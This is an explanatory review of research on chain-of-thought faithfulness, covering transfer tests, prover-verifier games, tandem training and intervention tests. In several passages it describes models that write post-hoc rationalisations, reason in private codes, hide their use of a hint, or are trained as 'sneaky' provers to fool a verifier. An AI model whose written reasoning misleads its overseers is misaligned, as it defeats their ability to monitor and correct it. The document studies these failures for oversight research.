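# Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness and Transfer: What It Shows When a Second Model Can Continue the Reasoning

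## What a reasoning trace is, and what faithful, legible and transferable mean

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Given a mathematics question, it sets up the problem, tries a method, checks a result and perhaps starts again, sometimes writing thousands of words before it states its answer. Researchers call the text between the question and the answer a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. People read traces to check an answer, to find where a solution went wrong, or to watch for signs that a model is about to do something its developers do not want. These uses assume that the trace is related to how the model reached its answer. Researchers disagree about how far this is true and how to test it. One proposed test is to give an unfinished trace to a different model and see whether that model can complete the reasoning.

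### How a model writes a trace, and what training rewards

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. Write x for the question, t for the trace and y for the answer. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, describe the process as two draws from the model's own probabilities:

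t ~ P(t | x), then y ~ P(y | x, t)

So the trace is one of the model's inputs when it answers, but its effect on the answer can vary. Deleting a line of t may reduce P(y | x, t) to almost zero, or P(y | x, t) may stay the same whatever t contains.

Developers train models to write long traces largely through reinforcement learning: the model attempts many problems, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, for the version in which a program does the scoring. The older method relied on a reward model, a second neural network that learns to imitate human preferences. RLVR puts a simple check of the final answer in its place. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, write the reward as

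R = α · R_ans + R_fmt

where R_ans is 1 if the final answer matches the known correct answer and 0 otherwise, R_fmt rewards well-formed output, and α is a weight.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes such training in detail. Its template has the model put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. For the first model, R1-Zero, the reward depended only on a correct answer and proper use of the tags. The model writes 16 responses to each question, and each response gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all 16 use the tags properly and four are right, each right response has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update then raises or lowers the probability of the whole response, including the trace. A right response with a careful derivation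 gets the same advantage as one with muddled reasoning that happened to end on the right number.

That reward does not require the trace to be true, readable or used. Liu and colleagues stress that such training rewards accuracy but does not reward making the answer depend on the trace. Still, when a model cannot solve a problem without written working, training will favour traces that help that model, though not necessarily anyone else, because they end in right answers more often. DeepSeek's algorithm also penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, which should slow any move away from ordinary prose, although DeepSeek replaced the copy every 400 steps. R1-Zero's traces read poorly and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added a reward for R1 equal to the share of words in the target language. A later stage scored whole responses, including traces, for harmful content.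 These additions affect how the trace is worded but do not check whether the model used the trace.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The debate rests on a distinction between plausible and faithful explanations that is older than reasoning models. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which discusses language-processing systems in general, calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output.

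Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap with an imaginary system that highlights words in a text to explain its decisions. It highlights random content words when it is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users do better with the highlights than without them, because the better-looking explanations accompany the right answers. But the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decided, so Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that users' success is not evidence of faithfulness. They also reject human ratings as evidence, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

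A trace differs from those highlights in one respect that matters. It comes before the answer and the model reads it, so it can be part of the reasoning as well as an account of it. Faithfulness then means that the trace reflects what in fact led the model to its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, split this into four requirements:

- Causal relevance: the steps make a difference. If someone can replace a step with its negation and still get the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
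- Causal dependence: the conclusion rests on the written steps and not on some other factor, such as a hint in the question that the trace never mentions.
- Completeness: the trace discloses every critical cause of the answer.
- Soundness: the steps follow the standards of correct reasoning.

A trace can meet these four conditions without reporting every internal computation, as long as it gives a correct, simplified account of the important causes. Barez and colleagues call the four jointly necessary, including soundness, but they also grant that a model can reason badly, and an accurate record of bad reasoning will be unsound. It seems cleaner to define faithfulness without requiring correct reasoning, so that a trace containing a mistake is faithful if the mistake produced the answer.

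Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation of a complex model will be perfectly faithful, since every explanation leaves something out. They ask for ways to measure whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful. Within a single trace, some steps may affect the answer while others don't. A step is decorative if it looks relevant but removing or changing it leaves the writer's answer the same.

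### Legibility and transfer

Legibility is how easily a given reader can follow the trace. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) take that reader to be a human with the same language skills as the user who asked the question. They score legibility from 0 to 4, and a confused or mistaken trace can still get a 4 if a person can follow it. They separately score coverage, which is whether the text contains all the steps a person would need to arrive at the same output. They say that neither score measures faithfulness.

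Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, give a trace to a weaker language model and count it as legible to the extent that it helps that model reach the correct answer. They criticize earlier work for defining legibility inconsistently. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found that as of autumn 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all reported something about legibility but meant different things by it.

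In transfer, a writer model produces a trace, and a reader model receives the question with either the whole trace or a prefix, which is the first part of the trace up to a chosen cut. Transfer succeeds when the reader reaches the intended answer. Papers also call the two models generator and receiver, speaker and listener, provider and receiver, or teacher and student. Studies differ in two ways that affect what a success means.

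The papers differ on which answer counts as intended. Lee and colleagues and Roytburg and colleagues require the correct answer. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) requires the writer's answer, correct or not.

Experiments also differ in what the reader may do with the prefix. The reader must answer immediately under a forced answer but may reason further under free continuation, so its own ability contributes more to the result in the second case. Both setups risk answer leakage, where the prefix already contains the final answer and the reader can copy it. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) therefore tracks how often the correct answer has already appeared, alongside the forced answers.

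Some authors define faithfulness or legibility in terms of transfer. Sivakumaran and colleagues call faithfulness a "multi-party property", meaning that an explanation is faithful if it enables a listener to reach the speaker's conclusion without seeing the speaker's answer. Transfer then shows faithfulness by definition, just as it shows legibility under the definition that Roytburg and colleagues adopt. Whether transfer correlates with faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense is a factual question, and using the word "faithfulness" for both obscures it.

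### One problem, four traces

How many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5? There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. Both counts include the six multiples of 15, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. Suppose four models all answer 47.

The first writes a *derivation*: "Multiples of 3: 33. Multiples of 5: 20. Multiples of both: 6. So 33 + 20 − 6 = 47." It works out the numbers as it writes and gets its answer from them.

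Another model writes exactly the same words, but as a *rationalisation*. The puzzle was in its training data, and it had recalled the answer, 47, before it wrote anything, so none of the steps contributed to the answer.

A third model writes the *shorthand* "moss tern, hale, drop finch". For this model, "moss tern" means 33, "hale" means 20 and "drop finch" means subtract 6. Changing one of these terms would change the model's answer.

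The last model writes *filler*, such as "Let me think carefully. This one needs care." It computes the answer internally, and none of the computation appears in the text.

| Trace | What led to 47 | Faithful? | Legible? | Transferable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation | The written steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rationalisation | Recall | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shorthand | The written steps, in a private code | Yes | Only to a reader that knows the code | Only to a reader that knows the code |
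| Filler | Computation that the text does not report | No | Yes, but there is no reasoning to follow | No: the reader must solve the problem unaided |

The last three correspond roughly to the failures that Liu and colleagues call post-hoc, encoded and internalised reasoning. It is debatable whether the shorthand is unfaithful. Davies and Bearman list hidden codes among the ways a trace can be unfaithful, but they mean text that misleads by reading like ordinary prose while carrying a second message. The shorthand doesn't mislead in this way. It records the steps the model used, though it is useless to nearly everyone. On the scales of Emmons and colleagues, it would get a 0 for legibility and might get a 4 for coverage, since they grade coverage as if someone had decoded the text. Filler would score high for legibility and low for coverage.

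Filler is empty rather than false. It may help the model that writes it, because each extra token gives the network another round of computation before it answers. In that case, any text in that place would serve the same purpose.

The derivation and the rationalisation matter most for the argument about transfer. A reader model receives the same question and trace in both cases, so it is equally likely to reach 47. Telling the two apart requires intervening on the writer, for instance by changing the 20 in its trace to 21 and checking whether its answer changes to 48. Transfer might still be informative across thousands of traces if those that a model relied on are easier to continue than those it did not, but this has to be tested.

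The same example shows why the details of a transfer test matter. If the derivation is cut after the 20, a reader that must answer at once may well give 53, the plain sum, whereas one that can keep reasoning could still subtract the overlap. If the cut comes after the 47, the reader can copy the answer. Now suppose the writer itself did not subtract the overlap and answered 53. A reader that follows the trace to 53 succeeds if the test scores agreement with the writer, but fails if it scores correctness. A reader that repairs the mistake and answers 47 fails the first test and passes the second. The writer's trace may still be entirely faithful to the reasoning that led to its wrong answer.

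### Three things called generalisation

Claims that transferable reasoning "generalises better" use the word in at least three ways.

Generalising can mean doing well on new kinds of problem, called out-of-distribution because they differ in kind from the model's training data. The size of the difference varies a good deal. Lee and colleagues, for example, train on one collection of mathematics problems and call other collections of mathematics problems out-of-distribution.

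*Agreement among samples.* Because its output involves chance, a model can give different answers to the same question. The usual measure of agreement is Maj@K, the accuracy of the most frequent answer among K sampled solutions, which mixes agreement with correctness. For example, the correct answer to a question might be 47. If 32 of 64 samples give 47, 20 give 53 and the rest are scattered, average accuracy on the question is 50% and Maj@64 counts it as correct. If all 64 give 53, Maj@64 counts the question as wrong even though the samples agree perfectly.

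*Agreement across models.* Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, say that an explanation generalises if it leads other models to the same answer, right or wrong. The idea is that an explanation that works for several models is more likely to capture something about the problem than a quirk of one model. They treat generalisation as related to faithfulness but distinct from it.

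Lee and colleagues move between all three. They reward agreement across models on the correct answer, read Maj@K as a sign of robust reasoning, and describe the result as "genuinely generalizable". The three may well occur together in practice, but none guarantees the others. A model that always forgets to subtract the overlap will answer 53 on every sample and may lead its readers to the same answer, but it will fail on every new counting problem of this type. A model that reasons in shorthand might do well on unfamiliar problems even if no other model can use its traces.

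### Two questions and four views

These definitions leave two questions open. The first is what a reader model's ability to continue a trace shows about the text and the model that wrote it. It might show that the trace is legible, that it is faithful, or only that it contains useful steps. The second is whether a model whose traces transfer well, perhaps because training rewarded transfer, also generalises better, and in which of the three senses.

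Researchers have taken four broad positions:

- Lee and colleagues and Sivakumaran and colleagues hold that reasoning another model can pick up and finish is better reasoning, because it is clearer and less tied to the peculiarities of one model.
- Barez and colleagues hold that a trace counts as an explanation only after tests on the model that wrote it, since text can look right and lead to the right answer without having produced it.
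- Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that intermediate tokens can improve a model's answers without being anything like thoughts, and that nobody should read them as a window on its thinking.
- Emmons and colleagues set faithfulness aside as something nobody can yet measure directly and ask about monitorability instead, meaning how well an overseer can predict or detect properties of a model's behaviour from its trace.

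## The case for judging a trace by whether another model can continue it

The first of these positions starts from how people explain things to each other. If a mathematician shares half a proof and a colleague who was stuck can now finish it, the half-proof probably contains real progress, but if the colleague is still stuck, it may have a gap. Lee and colleagues apply this idea to language models, writing that robust reasoning "should remain useful beyond the mind that produced it".

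### The argument from communication

Lee and colleagues argue that RLVR, which does not reward the reasoning steps themselves, can leave a model with fragile reasoning that succeeds on one attempt and fails on the next. If a different model can complete the start of a trace, that reasoning should be less fragile, because its success cannot depend on how the original model would have continued.

Pal and colleagues arrive at the same test through an interest in science. They want explanations from which people could learn something new about a disease or a theorem. They think such an explanation has to be understandable as well as accurate, and that it is understandable if it leads a new reader to the conclusion its author intended.

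Sivakumaran and colleagues go furthest, defining faithfulness itself by what a listener can do with the trace. They contrast it with correctness, which can be defined without a listener. They treat a prefix as something like a program in ordinary language, which a reader of similar ability should be able to run to its end. They assume that if the reasoning is logically sound, different readers will tend to reach the writer's answer.

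That assumption is about readers, so applying it to the writer needs a further argument. The most persuasive one is that the writer also reads its own trace. It produces its answer from the same text, and it learned to read from much the same kind of human writing as other models did. If "33 + 20 − 6" makes 47 almost certain for three other models, it would be odd if it had no similar effect on the model that wrote it. The exception is a writer that had already reached 47 before writing the trace, like the rationalising model in the counting problem example. The inference is therefore probable rather than certain, and it is strongest on problems that the writer cannot solve without written working.

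### Why the test appeals

A transfer test needs no human labels. Scoring readers on correctness requires only the answer key that RLVR already uses, and scoring them on agreement with the writer requires no answer key. The main alternative for supervising the steps of a trace is a process reward model, a second network that grades each step. Lee and colleagues point out that training one requires people to annotate a great many steps, and that using one brings back the risk of a writer learning to exploit an imperfect grader.

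The test also checks whether a model can use the text, whereas a human rating of clarity may only reflect how the text looks. The shorthand and the filler in the counting example both fail, even though the filler sounds thoughtful. Traces that skip steps also do badly if the reader is too weak to fill them in. Suppose a trace runs "33 multiples of 3, 20 multiples of 5, so 47". Each number is right, but the subtraction is missing, and a weak reader that receives everything before the 47 will probably answer 53. Roytburg and colleagues make this point about strong reasoning models in general, whose traces can read smoothly but leave out a step that only another strong model could fill in.

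The test catches more private shorthand when the reader is less like the writer. In the main experiment of Lee and colleagues, the writer and reader are two sizes of the same model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Sivakumaran and colleagues use three readers from different developers, which is better, though when Qwen3-14B is the writer, it is also one of the readers. If the writer and reader come from the same family of models, a habit the whole family shares could pass the test and still confuse readers outside it.

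### Prover-verifier games

The idea of training a strong model to suit a weaker reader predates these papers. Cem Anil and colleagues proposed prover-verifier games for yes-or-no questions in 2021. They borrowed from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a limited checker questions a powerful but untrusted prover. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), by Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, applied the idea to grade-school mathematics.

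They first trained a model with reward for correct answers alone. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each question in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct, were slower and less accurate on the trained model's solutions than on those from before the training. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that they made nearly twice as many errors.

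Kirchner and colleagues wanted solutions that a weaker model could check, and they split this into two conditions. Completeness means that the prover gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including those from a prover that is trying to fool it. No neural network meets either condition perfectly, so they aimed at approximations, in rounds:

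1. The prover writes many solutions to each problem, some of them wrong. The verifier, a model with about a thousandth of the prover's training compute, learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
2. The prover then trains against that verifier in two roles, which a line in its prompt selects. A "helpful" prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and a "sneaky" prover for incorrect ones that it scores highly.
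3. The new solutions, including the deceptions that worked, go into the verifier's training data for the next round. Both models restart from their original state, so only the data carries over.

The reward that worked best compares each solution with others that the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of that group. Then

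R = V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky)
R = −V′ if V′ > 0 and it does not
R = −1 if V′ ≤ 0

Suppose a helpful prover writes four solutions with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The average is 0.5, so V′ is 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. If the first is correct, it earns 1.5, and if the second is wrong, it loses 0.5. The last two each lose 1 even if they are correct. So a correct solution that fails to convince the verifier does worse here than a wrong one that is mildly convincing. Kirchner and colleagues chose this deliberately. If the verifier is improving, the sneaky prover should become steadily harder to train from round to round, but this did not happen when they tried a reward that put correctness first.

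With the chosen reward, the verifier became harder to fool. The helpful prover's accuracy rose over the rounds while its solutions stayed coherent, and by the end contractors judged them as reliably as they had judged the original model's solutions. This is the most important finding for the later work on transfer, because text that suited a small model also suited people, even though nobody had trained the prover on human judgments. Contractors got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this comparison comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

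OpenAI reports that the method improved accuracy only half as much as training on correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two accuracies at about 60% and 80%, and the gap is now usually called the "legibility tax". They avoid it by having one model solve the problem and a second, the translator, rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check. Their solver was right on 57.0% of test problems and the translated solutions on 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single prover that they trained in the older way. They acknowledge that part of this difference may arise because the single prover had no room to reason before it wrote its proof. They did not test the translations on people.

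Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it ends in the solver's answer. Such a translation may not be faithful as the previous section defines the word, because the translator writes after the answer exists and can give any valid reasoning that reaches it. That is not a defect in a proof. Kirchner and colleagues say that legibility in their sense lets someone check a solution while "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it". The prover-verifier work therefore supports the claim that training against a weak model can make text easier to check, but it was not meant to show that such text is a more accurate record of what the writer did.

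### Tandem training

In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) have a weaker model help write a solution, whereas a verifier only judges a finished one. They call a strong model's solution intelligible to a weaker model if control can pass to the weaker model at random points without causing failure, a property they name handoff robustness. The idea comes from work on chess, where a program trained to win alongside a weaker partner learns to play differently from one trained to win alone.

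West and colleagues give the example of proving that the first n whole numbers add up to n(n+1)/2. A strong model might start by defining a generating function, an advanced device that packs a whole sequence into one expression. This is valid, but many human partners couldn't continue from it. A proof that starts by induction, checking n = 1 first, is much easier to continue. West and colleagues could have written a rule favouring such openings, but they doubt that anyone can define intelligibility in advance for every audience, so handoffs use the partner's success or failure instead of a definition.

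During training, the strong model (the "senior") and the weak one (the "junior") write a single solution together. Each proposes the next token based on the question and the solution so far. At the start of each word, a coin toss decides whose proposal is used, and that model then finishes the word. A program checks the final answer, and the update makes the senior more likely to produce the joint solutions that reached the correct answer. The junior is never updated, and after training the senior works alone.

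In the main experiment, the senior was a small Llama-2 model with extra training on grade-school problems, which had taught it to put calculations in double angle brackets. The junior was a general Llama-2 model that did not use the brackets. The brackets appeared in 99% of the senior's answers before tandem training and disappeared within 20 updates. The senior's accuracy fell from 39% to 33%, still above the junior's 24%. In a control that ran the same training on solutions the senior wrote by itself, the brackets stayed at 99%, so they disappeared in the main experiment because of the junior's involvement. Accuracy also fell in the control, from 40% to 34%, so West and colleagues attribute the loss to their simple training algorithm. When the junior worked in another language, such as German, the senior switched to that language.

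This is good evidence that a senior adapts its notation and language to its partner. It is harder to tell from grade-school sums whether the senior also chose a line of reasoning that was easier to follow, as in the example of the induction proof. The main experiments trained the senior on the junior's words as well as its own, so some of the change may be imitation. But the brackets still disappeared in a supplementary experiment that gave the junior's words less weight.

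Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, update the senior only on words that it wrote itself. Senior and junior begin as identical copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and only the senior trains, on competition mathematics. They keep the handoffs at the level of words, because a senior that had to hand over at the end of each sentence could keep control by never ending one. For the final evaluation, where the senior has nothing to gain from such tricks, the two models take turns a whole reasoning step at a time. Handoff robustness then becomes a number:

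handoff robustness = accuracy with the junior ÷ accuracy alone × 100%

Here accuracy is the chance that at least one of four attempts is right. A senior with ordinary RLVR training scored 55.6% alone and 52.4% with the junior, a robustness of 94.3%. The tandem-trained senior scored 54.9% alone and 54.7% with the junior, a robustness of 99.8%. The two teams' scores differ by 2.3 points, about the standard error of each score. A weak senior can also have high robustness. When Jiao and colleagues used a strong penalty instead of tandem training to keep the senior close to the junior, robustness was 98.0%, but accuracy was only 50.2% alone and 49.2% together.

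They also caution that a successful handoff does not show that the junior model understood the senior. The junior may have used what it read, but it may also have corrected it, done a separate part of the problem, or solved much of the problem itself. The same caution applies to every test in which a second model continues the work.

### Four measures of transfer

The recent studies of transfer keep the weaker or different reader but drop the sneaky prover, and they score success in four ways. Here x is the question, p is the part of the trace that the reader receives, y is the writer's answer and y* is the correct one. R(x, p) is the reader's answer, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise.

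- *Correctness*: 1[R(x, p) = y*]. Lee and colleagues use this as a reward, with one reader and a cut at a random point between 30% and 90% of the response.
- *Sameness*: 1[R(x, p) = y]. Sivakumaran and colleagues add this up over three readers and over cuts at 25%, 50% and 75% of the trace, so a trace can earn from 0 to 9.
- *Agreement*: the share of pairs of readers i and j for which R_i(x, p) = R_j(x, p). Pal and colleagues give several models the whole trace, after another model has deleted any outright statement of the answer.
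- *The curve*: μ(k), the average of 1[R(x, p_k) = y*] over readers and traces, where p_k is the first k% of the steps. Roytburg and colleagues summarise the curve by its average height over all values of k.

The writer that does not subtract the overlap produces the trace "Multiples of 3: 33. Multiples of 5: 20. So 33 + 20 = 53." Three readers receive this trace up to the 20.

| Readers' answers | Correctness (47) | Sameness (53) | Agreement |
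|---|---|---|---|
| 53, 53, 53 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 53, 53, 47 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 47, 47, 47 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 53, 47, 48 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Agreement is 1 whether all three readers copy the mistake or all three repair it, so the score doesn't show which happened. The trace and the writer's computation are the same in every row, so all the variation comes from the readers.

Sameness is a better test of faithfulness than correctness is, because a faithful trace of bad reasoning should lead to the bad answer. Correctness is more suitable for judging usefulness. If sameness is used as a reward, a writer can earn it with simple, wrong reasoning that readers are likely to copy, so Sivakumaran and colleagues train for correct answers separately.

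Unlike a single cut, the curve shows how early in the trace the reader can reach the right answer. Suppose the correct derivation has four steps (33, then 20, then 6, then the sum), and the reader can add and subtract but would not think of the overlap on its own. If it must answer after each step, it is wrong after the first, gives 53 after the second, and is right after the third and fourth, so the curve's average height is 1/2. If the trace leaves out the 6 and jumps to 47, the reader is right only after the last of three steps, and the average falls to 1/3. A trace that opens with "The answer is 47" scores 1, the maximum, though it explains nothing. Roytburg and colleagues therefore compute a second figure from the point in each trace where the reader first succeeds. This figure is high when those points are spread evenly across the traces and low when they bunch together, as they do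 for a writer that always begins with the answer.

The curve for the writer that answers 53 would stay at zero for readers that follow its reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues would never draw this curve, because they keep only problems that all their writers solved. Their measure describes how well correct reasoning transfers but doesn't cover mistakes.

### What each measure assumes about the reader

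Correctness tells us something about the trace only if the reader could not have solved the problem alone. A reader that knows to subtract the overlap will answer 47 from the derivation, from filler or from a blank page. The remedy is to subtract the reader's unaided accuracy:

gain = P(R(x, p) = y*) − P(R(x) = y*)

Lee and colleagues do not subtract the reader's unaided ability from their reward, but it largely cancels out in training. Their method compares each response with others to the same question, and the reader's unaided ability is the same for the whole group. If the reader always succeeds, though, every trace earns the same transfer reward and the writer learns nothing from it. Comparing different readers or sets of problems by transfer score alone does not include this correction.

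If a trace is scored by whether the reader reaches the same answer as the writer, the reader has to follow the writer's reasoning even where it is wrong. A stronger model that corrects the writer's errors will lower the score of a trace that records them honestly, which is presumably why Sivakumaran and colleagues specify a "similarly capable" listener. Some matches will also be due to chance, since a reader that guesses on a yes-or-no question will match the writer half the time.

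Agreement among models is more impressive the more they would otherwise differ. Three of the five models in the study by Pal and colleagues have Qwen in their names, and models with a common ancestor may agree because they inherited similar tendencies. Pal and colleagues partly control for this by also measuring how often the models agree when the trace is empty. The comparison shows how much agreement the trace adds, but the models may still misread the trace in the same way.

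The curve requires a reader weak enough to need the steps but still able to use them. Roytburg and colleagues mainly use two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, that were not specially trained to reason. Kirchner and colleagues had similar trouble with verifiers at both extremes of size. Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, and when it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers suspected that the smaller verifier was too weak to check anything and that the prover could too easily predict the larger one's mistakes, but they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

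## The case for testing the model that wrote the trace

Correctness, sameness, agreement and the curve all depend on the question, the text and the reader. Sameness also uses the writer's answer, but none of the four measures uses information about how the writer reached it. If faithfulness is defined by what went on inside the writer, as it is by Barez and colleagues, none of these measures tests it directly.

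### The same-text argument

In the counting example, the derivation and the rationalisation are the same text, so they get the same transfer score, but only the derivation is faithful. Even a high transfer score from many readers is therefore not enough to establish that a trace is faithful.

Real models seldom write the same trace word for word, but the argument only needs a trace that the writer did not rely on to be as easy to continue as one that it did. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) describes a case that comes close. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, wrongly answered E to an algebra problem. Given a hint pointing to the correct answer, B, it wrote a coherent derivation of B that never mentioned the hint. Angdembay and colleagues consider this trace indistinguishable from genuine reasoning, so another model given it would presumably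 reach B too, even though the hint is probably part of why Llama answered B.

The argument also applies to human readers and model judges, since they too see only the text, but not to tests that change the text and ask the model that wrote it to answer again.

### What a correlation would have to show

Transfer could still be evidence of faithfulness if the traces that models rely on are usually easier to continue. How much evidence it provides depends on how much easier they are. Suppose a model relies on half of its traces. If readers can finish 90% of those and 80% of the others, a successful transfer raises the chance that the model relied on the trace from 50% to only 53%. If readers can finish only 30% of the others, it raises the chance to 75%.

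To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers would need many traces from real models, each with a transfer score and a separate measurement of whether the writer relied on the trace. They would also need to compare problems of similar difficulty. On an easy problem, the reader is likely to succeed and the writer has little need for its trace, so mixing easy and hard problems could make transferable traces look less faithful.

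Correctness is another confounder. Angdembay and colleagues studied FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of about 1,300 traces from four models, labelled by humans for faithfulness. They found that 69% of the traces labelled unfaithful ended in wrong answers, and that predicting unfaithfulness only from whether the answer was wrong gave an AUROC of about 0.70. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random unfaithful trace as more suspect than a random faithful one, and 0.5 is guessing. A transfer score that rewards correct answers could therefore correlate with faithfulness only because faithful traces are more often correct.

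The same study offers the reply some support. Angdembay and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to rate each trace for unfaithfulness using only the question and the model's response. Its AUROC was 0.83 among traces with correct answers and 0.68 among those with wrong ones, so the text seems to contain some information about whether it is faithful. But these scores measure agreement with human labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg reject as evidence of faithfulness, and GPT-4o-mini and the annotators may have reacted to the same surface features.

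The separate measurement is the hardest part to get. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) points out that there is no gold-standard metric for faithfulness when nobody knows the model's underlying reasoning, so researchers use existing tests as proxies. A correlation with one proxy would be weak evidence, but a correlation with several that fail in different ways would be more convincing.

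### Changing the writer's text

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced four tests that change a trace and measure the effect on the model that wrote it. Each test is meant to rule out one way a trace can be unfaithful, not to prove that it is faithful. Most of the experiments used a 175-billion-parameter assistant model from Anthropic and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with 100 traces per question. The traces were usually three to six sentences long.

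In one question, 30% of Huhulians own a TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The task is to find the share of all Huhulians who own at least four TVs, which is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%.

- *Cutting the trace short.* The researchers cut the trace after each sentence and ask for an answer at once. This is a forced-answer transfer test in which the writer is its own reader. If the model already answers 7.2% before it has multiplied anything, it did not need the multiplication.
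- *Inserting a mistake.* Another model rewrites one sentence so that it contains an error, such as 20% in place of 24%. The writer continues the trace from there and then answers. In this example it worked out 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The change of answer is evidence that it was using its text.
- *Paraphrasing.* Another model, which does not see the question, rewords the beginning of the trace, and the writer continues. If the exact wording carried hidden information, as in the shorthand "moss tern, hale, drop finch", accuracy should fall.
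- *Replacing the trace with filler.* The researchers put a row of dots where the trace was. If the trace only helped by giving the model more rounds of computation, the dots should help too.

Paraphrasing the trace left accuracy almost unchanged, and filler gave no improvement over having no trace. These results are evidence against private codes and hidden computation, respectively, in that model on those tasks. They may not hold for today's reasoning models, which write far longer traces and have had a kind of training that this model did not. A code based on the choice or order of facts might also survive paraphrasing.

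### The area over the curve

For the first two tests, Lanham and colleagues measure how often the writer's answer matches the one it gave after its full, original trace. In the truncation test, let a(k) be the share of matches when the model sees only a fraction k of the trace. At k = 1 the match is complete. The area over the curve, or AOC, is what remains above a(k):

AOC = 1 − ∫₀¹ a(k) dk

A high value means that the answer was still changing late in the trace. Suppose a(k) is 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the trace. Joining the points with straight lines gives

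area under the curve = 0.2 × (0.5/2 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 1/2) = 0.71

so the AOC is 0.29. If the values are 0.95, 0.95, 0.96, 0.98, 1 and 1, the area under the curve is 0.973 and the AOC is about 0.03. This second model would have given the same answer 95% of the time without writing anything.

Lanham and colleagues calculate the area separately for traces of each length and take a weighted average. Their results varied widely by task:

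| Task | AOC, trace cut short | AOC, mistake inserted | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
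| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model relied on its traces most on the tasks where it did worst without them, but the traces did not always make it much more accurate. On LogiQA they often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only about one point, and on HellaSwag they lowered accuracy.

Larger models often relied on their traces less. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, reliance fell as models grew and as the sums got easier, so low reliance may only mean that the problem was easy for that model. *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a post about the work, concludes that traces can be "quite faithful" for some combinations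 of task and model size.

A single area can also obscure how early the trace determined the answer. Suppose the model's answer matches its final answer 20% of the time with no trace, and every time once it is given at least the first 20% of the trace. The AOC is only 0.08, although the trace determined the answer in 80% of cases. It did so early, and the remaining text may have been checking. The agreement with no trace, a(0), is therefore worth reporting alongside the area.

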